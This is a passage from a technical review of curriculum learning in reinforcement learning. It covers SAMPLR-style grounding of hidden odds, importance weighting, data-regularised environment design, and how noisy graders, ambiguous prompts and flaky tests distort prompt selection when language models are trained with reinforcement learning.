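Jiang and colleagues report that SAMPLR's improvements are significant at p < 0.001 for 40% and 60% ice, and at p < 0.05 for 80%. The printed standard errors don't support such strong claims for every comparison. At 40%, SAMPLR's 100-point lead over domain randomization has a standard error of about 42, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.04. At 80%, the 20-point lead has a standard error of 13, which gives a p-value of about 0.14. The tests may have used more detailed data than the run averages. Based on the printed figures, the gains at 40% and 60% are probably real but less certain than the paper suggests.

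The amount of ice in training was also modest. Robust PLR and SAMPLR draw new roads from the true distribution, and with this experiment's settings they would draw roughly 20,000 in a run. About 700 of these would have an ice rate above 0.2, and only about nine would have one above 0.4. SAMPLR's students must have learned most of their skill on moderately icy roads and applied it to icier ones.

The gain is also harder to explain because the optimality result requires a student that can respond to its whole history, and the driving student's network had no memory. It received one image at a time, along with a dashboard showing its latest action and its return, so it had no direct way to count the icy tiles it had passed.

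For a student like this, the teacher can still distort the odds. Suppose two situations look the same in the current image, but 12 of the last 20 tiles were icy in one and none were in the other. The posterior means are 0.36 and 0.03. If the teacher makes the two histories equally common, the fictitious ice ahead averages about 19%, although the icy history almost never occurs on real roads. A student that can't tell the histories apart will learn from that average. Some of SAMPLR's advantage on icy tracks could therefore come from leftover caution as well as better car control. If so, the caution didn't noticeably lower its score at the true odds, where SAMPLR scored only 2 points less than naive grounding.

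### Robust PLR chose less ice

Jiang and colleagues measured the share of icy tiles among those the students visited in training. It was lower under Robust PLR than under domain randomization, and higher under SAMPLR. The Robust PLR result is the opposite of what one might expect from a teacher that looks for high regret, since ice makes the outcome of a drive more random and randomness can inflate estimated regret. The paper reports these shares only in a chart.

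They suggest that regret grows with the return a student can earn, and that clear roads allow higher returns. For example, suppose a perfect driver could earn 900 on a clear road and 200 on a very icy one, and the student earns 500 and 0. The student's regret is higher on the clear road (400) than on the icy one (200), even though it earns more than half of the possible return on the clear road and none on the icy one.

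The way PVL works probably adds to this effect. The student can't see the ice, so its predictions at the start are similar for all roads. If it expects 450 everywhere, a clear road that yields 500 gets a positive score, while an icy road that yields 0 produces mostly negative errors, which PVL discards. Each road's luck is fixed, so a teacher can collect lucky roads in its buffer. By contrast, in a coin-guessing game with a fresh toss each time, every level has the same mixture of good and bad luck, and its score reflects how much the results vary.

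SAMPLR also uses PVL, but it redraws the ice ahead before calculating the errors, so a clear road no longer has a built-in advantage over the prediction. The remaining variation is in how the student copes with the situations it gets into, and it is probably greater on icy roads, where the car often slides. This would explain why the two methods moved in opposite directions, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

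Robust PLR's curriculum was therefore distorted, but away from the noisier levels. Its students trained with too little ice and did worst at the true odds. The amount of noise alone doesn't determine which way a curriculum will drift, because the size of the rewards and the student's ability to predict them also matter.

### What the method requires

SAMPLR needs a simulator that can resume from any state in the middle of an episode, not just restart a level. Many simulators can do this or can be modified to, but a physical robot can't go back to the middle of a skid. Jiang and colleagues suggest replacing the simulator with a learned model of the environment, which they leave to future work. Any errors in that model would affect every update.

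The method also needs a correct posterior, which is harder to get when the student has partial evidence. If a dark patch on the road raises the true chance of ice from 5% to 17%, a program that redraws the ice at the overall rate of 5% on every bend would teach the student that patches don't predict ice. The driving task had no such clues, and the program had access to which of the visited tiles were icy. Jiang and colleagues propose training a network to predict the posterior when nobody can calculate it, much as Hu and colleagues did for Hanabi.

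Another assumption is that every level in the true distribution also occurs in the curriculum. Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-seeking teacher can violate this assumption by presenting only levels with irreducible regret, as the standard teacher did in their game with six levels. If the teacher presents only T-mazes, a student trained with SAMPLR will learn the right odds for the turn but nothing about ordinary mazes.

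An ideal SAMPLR teacher would escape this objection because it would measure the student's shortfall at the true odds. In the T-mazes, that shortfall drops to zero once the student has learned the best turn, and the teacher would then move on. The actual program would not move on, because redrawing a hidden fact doesn't remove the luck from PVL. With evenly split T-mazes, the student's return exceeds its prediction by 1 half of the time, so the PVL at the fork stays at 0.5. An ordinary maze with a reward of 0.9, treated as a single decision, has a PVL of 0.9p(1 − p), where p is the student's chance of earning the reward. This never exceeds 0.225, so the T-mazes would score higher throughout training.

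The replay rule helps keep the teacher from concentrating on a few levels in the buffer. In the driving experiment, 70% of a level's replay probability depended on how long ago the program had last scored it, and only 30% on the score itself. But the rule doesn't help levels that have dropped out of the buffer, and neither do the random draws, since the student doesn't learn from them.

The evidence for fictitious transitions in curricula still comes largely from this one driving task. Jiang's thesis, published a year later, gives the same table of results, and the follow-up projects it describes do not test the correction again. They extend level replay to competitive games, world models and learned learning algorithms. Jiang and colleagues argue that the correction could be added to most other curriculum methods. This is plausible because it changes the student's updates and needs only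 a level from the teacher.

Finally, the correction requires knowing the true odds and which facts they apply to. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is possible in games of chance, where the rules specify the odds, and in settings with good data. The article *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* accepts the assumption of a resettable simulator as reasonable, but calls it "rarely practical" to assume that a designer can separate out the relevant parameters and knows their true distribution.

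## Grounding when the true distribution has to be estimated

Jiang and colleagues knew the odds of ice in their driving task because they had set them. A designer preparing a car for real roads is more likely to have records from a few hundred roads, or a list of routes the car will have to drive. The program can use this information to weight each training level by how common it really is, to generate levels that resemble the recorded ones, or to choose levels that help with the listed routes.

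### Weighting levels by how common they are

The first option is importance sampling, also called *importance weighting*. Suppose 1 road in 16 is icy in the world, but the teacher makes 1 in 2 icy. Dividing each true probability by the teacher's gives the weights:

Icy road: (1/16) / (1/2) = 1/8

Clear road: (15/16) / (1/2) = 15/8

As before, holding speed earns 10 on a clear road and 0 on ice, while slowing down always earns 8. Without weights, holding speed averages 5 in training, so the student learns to slow down. With weights, holding speed averages ½ × 15/8 × 10 = 9.375, the same as on real roads, so the student learns to hold its speed.

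Unequal weights make averages less precise. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted levels that would give the same precision if returns varied equally on all levels:

(Σw)² / Σw²

For 1,000 roads, half of them icy, this is about 566. The table shows what happens as the teacher adds more ice.

| Icy roads in training | Weight if icy | Weight if clear | Effective size of 1,000 roads |
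|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.125 | 1.875 | 566 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.069 | 9.375 | 114 |
| 999 in 1,000 | 0.063 | 937.5 | 1 |

In the last row, a single clear road determines nearly the whole result. If the teacher presents no clear roads, weighting cannot make up for their absence. Importance weighting therefore also needs the shared support that SAMPLR assumes, as *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization* (2021) states.

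Here too, weighting undoes part of the curriculum, because the 500 icy roads count only as much as 62.5 unweighted ones. The lower weight is right for choosing a speed, because icy and clear roads require opposite actions. But nothing the student learns on clear roads conflicts with what it learns about recovering from a skid, so the lower weight only slows that learning.

### Rare events with large consequences

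Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, used importance weights to train agents for rare but important events, such as winds that can crash a helicopter. Frank, Mannor and Precup had tried something similar in 2008, but their method required the designer to know which events mattered. OFFER doesn't need that knowledge because it adjusts the odds during training. It runs an episode under altered odds, makes a weighted update to the policy, then changes the odds to reduce the variance of those updates, and repeats. The weighted updates are correct on average for any choice of odds, as long as none of them is zero.

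In one test, a car had to climb a hill. In 1 episode out of 100, the landscape shifted and the penalties were 1,000 times larger. Over 48 runs, the same learning method trained at the true odds made almost no progress on the average penalty. It learned to handle ordinary episodes, but they contributed little to that average. OFFER did much better. It raised the share of rare episodes to about 80% when the student could tell which kind of episode it was in, and to about 90% when it couldn't. The second case resembles invisible ice, since one policy has to serve both kinds of episode and the right balance depends on the rare episodes' true frequency of 1%.

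By the formula above, 1,000 episodes with a 90% share of rare ones have an effective size of only about 102. That figure is misleading here because returns differ so much between ordinary and rare episodes. Suppose an ordinary episode always has a penalty of 1 and a rare one a penalty of 1,000. At the true odds, the average penalty is 10.99 and the standard deviation is about 99. With 90% rare episodes, the weighted penalties are 9.9 for an ordinary episode and 11.1 for a rare one, so the average is still 10.99 but the standard deviation is only about 0.4.

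The ice example doesn't get this benefit. Compared with slowing down, holding speed gains 2 on a clear road and loses 8 on ice. The standard deviation of that difference is about 2.4 whether roads are sampled at the true odds or half are made icy and the results are weighted to correct for it. Importance weighting therefore helps most when a rare fact has very large consequences. *FIRE* (2022) applies it to computer networks, sampling server failures more often than they occur. Its weights also require the true probability of a failure.

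Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, compared two ways to focus an agent's training on the tasks it was furthest from solving. One draws those tasks more often, while the other draws all tasks equally and gives the hard ones larger weights. The two are equivalent on average, but on four small mazes, over 50 runs, drawing hard tasks more often needed much less data. Weighting did worse even than treating all the tasks equally. The hardest maze needed about four times as many episodes as the easiest for an equally accurate update, and increasing a task's weight does not provide more episodes.

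This result doesn't carry over directly, because grounding uses weights in the opposite direction, to bring an uneven curriculum back to the true odds. It does suggest that the student will learn least reliably from whatever the teacher presents too rarely, which in the ice example is the clear roads.

### Estimating the weights

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe several ways to estimate the ratio of true to training probability from samples of both distributions. A strong curriculum moves the training distribution away from the true one, and Kimura and Hino warn that the estimates become much less accurate when the two are far apart.

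When some facts are hidden, the designer also needs a sample that reveals them. If icy and clear roads look the same to the camera, a ratio estimated from images will be about 1 for both, so it won't correct anything.

An imperfect clue can still be enough to estimate how common icy bends are. Suppose again that a dark patch appears on 80% of icy bends and 20% of clear ones. If a share q of real bends is icy, patches appear on 0.2 + 0.6q of them. A designer who has only photographs of real bends, and finds patches in 23.75% of them, can work out that q is 1/16. Kimura and Hino describe a general version called Black Box Shift Estimation, which uses a classifier's predictions in place of the patches.

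This works only if patches are as closely linked to ice in the real world as in the simulator, and if that link is strong. Here, an error of 1 percentage point in the share of bends with patches changes the estimate of q by 1.7 points. If patches appeared on 52% of icy bends and 50% of clear ones, the same error would change the estimate by 50 points.

Large weights can also make training unstable. One remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which Kimura and Hino describe as accepting some bias in return for stability. In the ice example, taking square roots changes the weights to about 0.35 and 1.37 and raises the effective size of 1,000 roads from 566 to 742. But icy roads then count as 20.5% of the total instead of 6.25%. Slowing down is better when more than 20% of roads are icy, so the student slows down everywhere, even though the designer had the correct odds.

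### Generating levels from a sample

A designer can try to avoid generating unrealistic levels instead of correcting for them afterwards. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called data-regularised environment design, which assumes that the designer has a limited sample of levels from the true distribution but doesn't know the distribution itself.

The researchers tested it on mazes in which the student sees only the squares next to it. Moss tends to be near the goal and lava far from it, so a good student searches mossy areas first. The simulator can just as easily build mazes with this pattern reversed, where the same strategy would lead the student away from the goal. They started with 512 sample mazes that followed the pattern.

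Before training, they fitted a *variational autoencoder* to the sample. This is a pair of neural networks, one that compresses each maze into a short code and another that rebuilds a maze from a code. To generate new mazes, the program takes two sample mazes, picks codes between theirs and rebuilds mazes from those codes. The student plays each new maze without learning from it. The maze enters the buffer if the student solves it at least once and its absolute value loss is higher than that of the lowest-scoring generated maze.

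The program also introduces generated mazes gradually. At first the student trains only on the 512 originals, and as training continues, the program increasingly uses the scores to choose between originals and generated mazes.

Garcin and colleagues compared this with domain randomization, Robust PLR, ACCEL and two methods restricted to the 512 originals, running each method five times. On 2,048 new mazes from the same distribution, their students' returns were 1.2 times those of the next best method. On 448 mazes that followed the pattern but would almost never appear in the sample, their students solved twice as many as the next best method. On 216 mazes with nine times the area of the training mazes, they solved three times as many.

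The gradual schedule probably explains much of this. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with random edits but kept the schedule, the method still beat all the others except the full version. When they used random edits without the schedule, it did much worse, even though the buffer started with the same 512 mazes. Keeping the student close to real levels early on therefore helps even without a learned model.

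As the fruit game showed, a realistic generator doesn't prevent the shift that comes from selecting levels afterwards. Garcin and colleagues saw a similar effect in Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games, using only a fixed set of training levels. In three of the games, choosing levels by value loss failed to beat uniform sampling. They propose measuring the effect with the *ShiftGap*, which is the student's average return with levels weighted as the teacher presents them, minus its average return with all levels weighted equally. In Miner, one of the three games, this gap matched how much lower students scored on the training levels than they did with uniform sampling.

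The sample also limits what a generator can learn. In the driving task, about 1 road in 2,100 has an ice rate above 0.4, so a sample of 512 roads has a 79% chance of including none of them. Mixing two sample roads can put a sharp bend from one together with ice from the other, but it would probably not produce more ice than either has. The good results on rare mazes show that a generator can make useful new combinations, but that is easier than guessing how extreme a single feature can become.

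In robotics, *Grounded Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also matches simulated tasks to real ones, and its teacher takes into account the robot's past tasks and its performance on them. On the BARN navigation tasks, the robot's success rate was 6.8% higher than with a leading curriculum method and 6.5% higher than with a curriculum designed by experts. Those figures are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the matching contributed. *GACL* (2025) describes keeping generated tasks relevant to real use as one of the most critical and least explored problems in applying automatic curricula to robots.

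### Steering towards known tasks

If the designer knows which tasks the student will face, the teacher can choose whatever training helps with those tasks, however unlike them it looks. In *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the starting point is the *gradient* g(c), the direction in which the student's policy should change to improve its return on task c. If the student takes a small step along g(c), its return on the target task improves by roughly

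η⟨g(c), g(target)⟩

where η is the size of the step and the brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two directions agree and negative when they conflict. The teacher picks the task with the highest value. For a basic learning algorithm and a single target task, the paper proves that the number of steps needed to come within ε of the best return grows only as log(1/ε).

This rule handles some kinds of noise well. When a student guesses a fair coin, no change to its policy improves its average return, so the gradient is zero and the teacher does not favor that task. Now suppose the target is a mix of T-mazes, 90% with the goal on the left and 10% with it on the right. Turning left more often improves the return on the mix and in left-goal mazes, but lowers it in right-goal mazes, so the teacher presents only left-goal mazes. Although these training odds are wrong, the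 student learns to turn left every time, which is correct for the mix, because the teacher checks every choice against the target.

These examples go beyond what the paper covers, because its student is told which task it is doing and so has no hidden facts of this kind to guess. One drawback of the rule is that the teacher might avoid icy roads until the student had settled on a speed, because ice would teach the student to slow down, which conflicts with the target if ice is rare. Another is that if the student never earns any reward on the target, that gradient is zero and all tasks tie. The practical version of the method instead looks for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard and are closely related to the target.

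### Grounding whole levels or only the hidden facts

Matching whole levels to the true distribution makes hard levels as rare in training as they are in the world. Suppose 1 road in 100 has hairpin bends and, independently, 1 in 16 is icy. A set of 1,000 training roads matched to that distribution will include about 10 with hairpins, and probably at most one with both hairpins and ice. With naive grounding, the teacher can put hairpins on 500 roads and keep ice at its real rate, so about 31 will have both. The student can see the hairpins, so their higher frequency doesn't distort what it learns about the ice.

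In the driving experiment of Jiang and colleagues, domain randomization matched entire roads to the true distribution, while naive grounding let the teacher choose the visible part. At the true odds, naive grounding scored 37 points more than domain randomization. The difference has a standard error of about 24, so it is only weak evidence for letting the teacher choose. The advantage was clearer in the fruit game.

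Matching whole levels is safer when the designer doesn't know which facts are hidden, or when visible features carry information about hidden ones. In the moss mazes, a designer could get the odds of every goal position right and still mislead the student by letting the teacher place the moss. Garcin and colleagues avoid this by generating the entire maze from the sample. Their teacher still favours levels with high value loss, so a designer can match whole levels and keep at least some of the curriculum.

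As a compromise, the teacher can choose the visible part of a level and a learned model can fill in the hidden part. The model must then estimate the odds of what is hidden separately for each kind of visible layout, which takes more data. A sample of 512 roads would include only about five with hairpins, far too few to tell whether ice is more common on them than on other roads.

### When the estimated odds are wrong

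In the fruit game, the apple is correct 70% of the time, and the banana is the better choice as long as the apple is correct less than about 77% of the time. Suppose a designer checks 20 real levels and finds that the apple is correct in 16. At this estimated rate of 80%, apples average 2.4 and bananas 2.0, so the student learns to eat the apple. In real use, this earns an average of 2.1 instead of 3.0. An estimate of 60% would have been equally far from the truth but harmless, because the banana would still have been the better choice.

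The chance of finding at least 16 apple levels out of 20 is about 24%. With 100 levels, the chance of an estimate above the threshold is about 8%, and with 1,000 it is negligible. The ice example needs much less data, because the true rate of 6.25% is far below the 20% at which slowing down becomes better. A designer who checks only 16 bends has a 1.5% chance of estimating a rate above 20%.

A better correction method does not help if it uses the same wrong estimate. Evidence within an episode can help if the student has memory. Suppose the designer wrongly assumes that ice rates follow a Beta(1, 3) distribution, with a mean of 25%. A student that has learned to act on this assumption slows down at first, but after two clear tiles its estimate falls to 17% and it should hold its speed. In the fruit game, the student gets no such evidence before it must choose.

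Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating the odds from real samples that arrive during training, which would let the program correct an early mistake. The designer could also give the teacher a range of plausible odds instead of a single figure. Suppose the designer believes only that the apple is correct between 60% and 80% of the time. The teacher chooses odds within that range, and the program compares the student with the best single policy for those odds.

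If the student eats the banana with probability b, it falls 0.4b short of the best policy when the apple is correct 80% of the time, and 2.2(1 − b) short when the apple is correct 60% of the time. Choosing b = 11/13 minimizes the larger of the two shortfalls, making both about 0.34. At the true odds of 70%, a student with this b would average 2.86, compared with 2.1 for the one trained on the 80% estimate.

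## Noisy answers, graders and programs in tasks written by language models

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, and a program or another model grades the answer. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like those that passed. Some systems choose their training prompts from a large pool, and others have a language model write new ones. Many of these systems score prompts much as the teachers in earlier sections score mazes.

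The prompt replaces the level, and the model that answers it, usually called the *solver*, replaces the student. The scores are calculated from the *pass rate* p, the share of repeated attempts that pass. The aleatoric part is whatever affects the grade but can't be inferred from the prompt, such as which of two readings the answer key assumes.

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the solver make a group of attempts at each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare and the solver learns nothing. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, give the chance of this for a group of G attempts:

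p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts, the chance that all get the same result is 0.8% at a pass rate of 50% and 43% at 10%, so choosing prompts near 50% avoids a lot of wasted computing. Mahrooghi and colleagues train a small network to predict √(p(1−p)), where p is the pass rate, for prompts the solver has not yet tried. With a pool of over 3 million maths problems, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 48.3% to 52.6% after the same number of training steps.

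### Eight attempts at two prompts

In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) use the learnability score p(1−p). They usually estimate it from eight attempts per question and keep the highest-scoring quarter of the candidates. On maths datasets, their solvers matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps.

Suppose such a filter receives two prompts. The first asks for a poem, and its grader passes half of all poems at random. The second is a hard but sound maths problem with a reliable grader, and the solver gets it right 10% of the time.

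| | Poem with a coin-flip grader | Hard, sound problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that all eight grades agree | 0.8% | 43% |
| Average score from eight attempts | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Most that practice can add to the pass rate | 0 | 90 points |

If the filter has room for only one of them, it keeps the poem about 90% of the time and the maths problem less than 3% of the time. In the remaining cases, their scores tie. From a pool of 20 such poems and 380 such problems, a filter that keeps 100 prompts will keep about 19 of the poems, so their share rises from 5% to about 19%. The poems keep their high score however long the solver trains, as the coin-guessing levels do.

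Mahrooghi and colleagues give a formula that shows what the filter misses. The size of the average update, before GRPO's clipping, is

√(p(1−p)) × ‖g(pass) − g(fail)‖

where g(pass) is the average change that would make the passing answers more likely, and g(fail) is the same for the failing ones. With a coin-flip grader, both groups contain the same mixture of poems, so the second factor is zero even though the first is at its maximum. A single group of eight still moves the solver in some random direction, but these movements cancel out on average. Mahrooghi and colleagues point out that the first factor alone does not determine the size of the update, but it is the one their network predicts.

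*Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025) presents Exploratory Iteration, a method that creates new tasks by taking a solver's earlier answer and asking the solver to improve it. The method keeps the tasks whose returns vary most within a group of attempts. The paper justifies this variance score for deterministic tasks, which all of its tasks are, and leaves a version for tasks that involve randomness to future work.

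Judging from the formulas, random grades would affect the method in two ways. A new task starts with its parent task's score, so a score inflated by a noisy grader would pass to descendant tasks until the program measured them. The reward also counts improvements but not losses, so if the same answer got a slightly different grade each time, it would earn a reward about half the time.

### Four ways for noise to enter

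A noisy prompt does the most damage when its pass rate is near one half, because a variance filter is most likely to keep it then. If the pass rate is near zero, the filter drops the prompt, which may lose a useful task but doesn't waste training on it.

| Source of noise | Example | Effect on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Several defensible answers | "What is the average of 1, 2, 2 and 7?" The mean is 3 and the median is 2. | Towards one half if the solver is torn between the two, towards zero if the answer key uses a reading it rarely picks |
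| Reference answer from a majority vote | Of ten attempts, five give 12, four give 15 and one gives 20, so 12 becomes the reference. | Towards one half if two answers compete, towards one if the solver keeps making the same mistake |
| Noisy grader | A model judge passes an essay, then fails the same essay on a second reading. | Towards one half if it errs equally in both directions, towards zero if it mostly rejects good answers |
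| Unstable code or tests | A correct program sometimes exceeds the time limit because the machine is busy. | Down from one towards one half for a mastered task, towards zero for a hard one |

These directions follow from how each system calculates its pass rate. The experiments measure parts of the problem, but they mostly don't measure how noise affects which prompts a filter keeps.

### Questions with two answers

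Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one language model. The *challenger* writes maths questions and the solver answers them. Nobody supplies an answer key, so the program has the solver answer each question ten times and uses its most common answer as the reference. If p̂ is the share of attempts that match the reference, the challenger's reward is

1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

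minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where three to seven of the ten attempts match.

This filter can keep ambiguous questions, although Huang and colleagues argue that it also removes them, because very low agreement often means that a question is unclear. Agreement falls that low only when there are many competing answers. If the solver is equally likely to give 2 or 3 as the average in the example above, the question passes the filter 89% of the time. Even if ten answers were equally likely, the filter would drop the question only 40% of the time, because three of the ten attempts often match by chance.

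When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, the solver's average score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 on maths tests and from 31.2 to 26.7 on general reasoning tests. The filter also removes questions that are too easy, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit comes from removing ambiguous ones.

Ambiguity in R-Zero probably doesn't last as long as the noise from a coin-flip grader. If 3 wins the vote, training makes the solver more likely to read "average" as the mean. Its answers then agree, and similar questions drop out as too easy. The solver could also learn this convention from a fixed answer key that always used the mean. The ambiguity is irreducible only if the reading varies between questions and the prompt doesn't show which one applies, as with the two T-mazes.

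### Labels that get worse as questions get harder

Huang and colleagues checked the reference answers to 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The share of reference answers that matched fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A second check, using Gemini's answers instead, gave lower figures.

| Round | Correct reference answers | Solver's average maths score |
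|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 |

Part of the decline comes from harder questions. The first-round solver got 59% of the first set right but only 47% of the third. The filter may also contribute, because it tends to select questions with close votes. Suppose the solver gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote among ten attempts picks the right answer about 27% of the time, and another ten attempts could give a different result. The question still passes the filter 82% of the time. Huang and colleagues measured the decline in accuracy, but not how much of it comes from selecting close votes.

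The solver's maths score was highest in the third round, when more than half of the reference answers were wrong. But a smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after the first round, when 71% were right. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are not the only cause of the eventual collapse, and probably not the main one. They suggest that a model trained only on its own output can also lose variety and amplify its biases.

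In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the solver also labels its own training questions, but its labels became more accurate over three rounds. Those questions came from an existing pool, so no challenger was making them harder. The training methods differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that the decline in R-Zero's label accuracy has more to do with the new questions than with self-labelling.

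### Graders that make mistakes

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a grader by two error rates: ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers it passes, and ρ⁻ is the share of right answers it rejects. If the solver is right with probability p, the observed pass rate is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)p

If a grader passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, a prompt the solver never gets right has a pass rate of 20%, and one it always gets right has a pass rate of 80%. Both have a learnability score of 0.16. A sound problem that the solver gets right 10% of the time scores only 0.09 with a reliable grader.

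According to *Checking the Checkers*, the same errors multiply the solver's learning signal by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which is 0.6 here and 0 for a grader that flips a coin. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that training makes right answers more common when this quantity is positive and rarer when it is negative. Grader errors can therefore raise a prompt's score while reducing what the solver learns from it.

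Some graders err mostly in one direction. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give the example of a program that compares answers character by character and rejects 1/e² − 1/6 because the answer key has the equivalent (6 − e²)/(6e²). If the solver always writes the first form, its pass rate is zero and a filter drops the question. If it uses each form half the time, the question gets the highest possible score, but it can only teach the solver which form to write.

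Plesner and colleagues also measured how much noise training can tolerate. They trained a model on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and flipped some of the results. When they flipped all the results in a group of attempts together 20% of the time, the average reward on new problems stayed within 1 percentage point of its value without noise (95% interval for the difference: −2.9 to +1.8 points). Performance fell substantially when they flipped 40% or more.

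The type of noise also mattered. The table gives the final reward for one model, Qwen3 8B, with 10% noise. The middle two rows are averages over only two runs.

| What they flipped | Final reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 |
| All tests for one attempt | 0.863 |
| Single test results | 0.852 |
| All tests for the whole group | 0.883 |

Flipping every result in a group turns three passes out of eight into five out of eight, which leaves the variance unchanged, so a variance filter would not detect it. Flipping results separately for each attempt adds variance to prompts the solver always passes or always fails, so a filter would tend to select those prompts. This second type of noise also did more harm in these experiments.

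This last step is an inference, because the study used the same noise rate for every problem and did not test a variance filter. When some prompts are noisier than others, a filter could select a training batch with a much higher error rate than the pool. Tolerance of 20% noise in the pool therefore does not guarantee good results after selection.

Real graders also make errors that depend on the answer. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model judge that predicted their results. The best reward was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each judge's figure comes from a single run, and the two judges differ in more than their error rates.

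*J-Zero* (2026) extends the R-Zero approach to tasks where a judge gives a continuous score, and it selects tasks on which the scores vary widely. This variation includes both real differences in quality and any inconsistency in the judge. Even if all the answers were equally good, an inconsistent judge would still score them differently, and the task could look useful.

### Regret from reward-model scores

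Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, apply minimax regret directly to chat assistants. Their system, eva, uses a *reward model*, a network that predicts how much people will like a response. Since nobody knows the best possible response, eva has the solver write several and estimates regret as

highest score − lowest score

In the version that trains on fresh responses as it goes, eva subtracts the average score instead of the lowest. It then draws prompts with probability proportional to this estimate and has a language model write variations on them.

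A reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time, so the noise comes from differences in wording. Suppose eight responses are equally good, but the reward model's errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The gap between the highest and lowest scores then averages about 2.8σ, and the gap between the highest score and the mean averages about 1.4σ. This is the same upward bias as in MaxMC. Ye and colleagues assume a perfect reward model in their theory, but warn that an inaccurate one can lead to bad behaviour.

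They compared several ways of selecting prompts. The win rates below are from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts.

| How eva selects prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 57.5% |
| Variance of the scores | 54.8% |
| Highest minus average | 60.0% |
| Highest minus lowest | 60.1% |

Selecting by variance did worse than choosing at random, while both regret estimates did better. Inconsistent scores raise all three measures, so this result doesn't show that the regret estimates avoid noise. The difference may come from how strongly each measure concentrates training on certain prompts. If the scores for one prompt are three times as spread out as those for another, eva draws the first prompt three times as often when it uses the gap and nine times as often when it uses the variance. With 500 prompts, each win rate also has a sampling error of about 2 points.

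Ye and colleagues also found that eva gained more from better reward models. This is consistent with noisy scores leading to bad selections, but the same reward model also trains the solver, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of better prompts from that of better feedback.

### Running a program twice

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model writes short Python programs and solves tasks based on them, such as predicting a program's output. The computer runs each program to get the correct answer. The model's reward for proposing a task is 1 − p, where p is the solver's pass rate, or 0 if the solver always passes or always fails. The reward is therefore highest for tasks the solver passes only rarely.

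Before accepting a task, the system runs the program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. The paper's stated reason is that answers about a random program are hard to verify. As a side effect, the check keeps noise out of the curriculum, though the paper suggests that later versions could include random programs.

Two runs are a weak test of randomness, since a program that prints the result of a fair coin toss passes half the time. But the system gives a reward of −1 for a rejected proposal. If the coin program passes, the solver guesses its stored output half the time, so the average reward for proposing it is

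½ × ½ + ½ × (−1) = −0.25

A deterministic program that the solver gets right 10% of the time scores 0.9, so even this weak test discourages obvious randomness, at least by this calculation.

The test can miss programs whose outputs change slowly. A program that prints the current date will pass if both runs happen on the same day, but its stored answer will be wrong the next day. *Absolute Zero* also blocks a list of Python packages for safety, which may rule out some of these programs.

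Running a program twice before training also doesn't catch tests that fail only occasionally. If a busy machine makes correct solutions time out 30% of the time, a task the solver has mastered has a pass rate of 70% and a learnability score of 0.21. A task with reliable tests that the solver gets right 10% of the time scores only 0.09, so the filter selects the mastered task over it. *Rate or Fate?* describes tests for code as sparse and increasingly written by models, so errors in them may become more common.

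### Telling ambiguity from difficulty

Some work from 2026 seeks a better signal than one solver's inconsistency. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) criticizes R-Zero's reward for measuring only how confused the solver is. The paper is mainly about whether a question teaches the solver to use tools, but the criticism also applies to ambiguous questions.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) adds a reward for questions on which different solvers disagree. Two of the three solvers are the same model at different levels of sampling randomness, and the third is a model from another family. Each solver answers ten times, and the program compares their most common answers. The extra reward is 0 if all three agree, 0.58 if one differs and 1 if all three differ. After one round, the average score on competition maths was 1.34 points higher than with R-Zero's reward,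 while the score on easier problems was 0.60 points lower.

This reward may find harder questions, but it doesn't separate them from ambiguous ones. Suppose that, when asked for an average, all three solvers answer 2 half the time and 3 the other half. Their most common answers will all match only a quarter of the time, so the question earns an extra reward of about 0.43, even though the solvers give each answer with the same probability. Comparing how often each solver gives each answer would reveal this, much as WAKER's ensemble compares average predictions. But if each solver favoured a different reading of the question, that comparison would show the same kind of disagreement as a hard question.

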